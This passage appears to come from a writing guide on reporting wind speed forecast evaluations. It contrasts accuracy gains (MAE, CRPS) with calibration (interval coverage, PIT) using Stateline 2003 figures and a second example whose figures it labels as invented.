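A paper can describe a gain in accuracy clearly without suggesting that calibration improved too. The Stateline figures for the autoregressive method would support this statement:

From May to November 2003, the autoregressive method predicted wind speed at Stateline two hours ahead with a lower MAE than persistence (1.53 compared with 1.61 m/s) and a lower CRPS (1.12 compared with 1.20 m/s). But it was not better calibrated. Its 50% intervals covered 55.6% of outcomes, compared with 50.9% for persistence, and its PIT histogram was humped. The forecasts need recalibration before users rely on the intervals.

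If the researchers had not checked coverage or PIT values, they could replace everything after the CRPS with "We did not test calibration."

The second statement describes a tested gain in calibration, with invented figures for next-day wind forecasts at 50 stations:

> Over three years of forecasts that neither model was trained or recalibrated on, coverage of the 90% intervals rose from 82.3% with the old model to 89.6% with the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the new figure, calculated from 20-day blocks that kept all stations together, is 88.8% to 90.4%, which is within the 2-point tolerance we set before the test. In each of four regions and four seasons, coverage was between 87% and 92%, and every confidence interval was within our wider tolerance of 85% to 95%. The average interval width rose from 5.4 to 6.5 m/s. The RMSE was 2.0 m/s for both models, and the CRPS fell only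 from 1.14 to 1.13 m/s. We did not test other nominal levels, the total wind over all stations or the probabilities of winds above 20 m/s.
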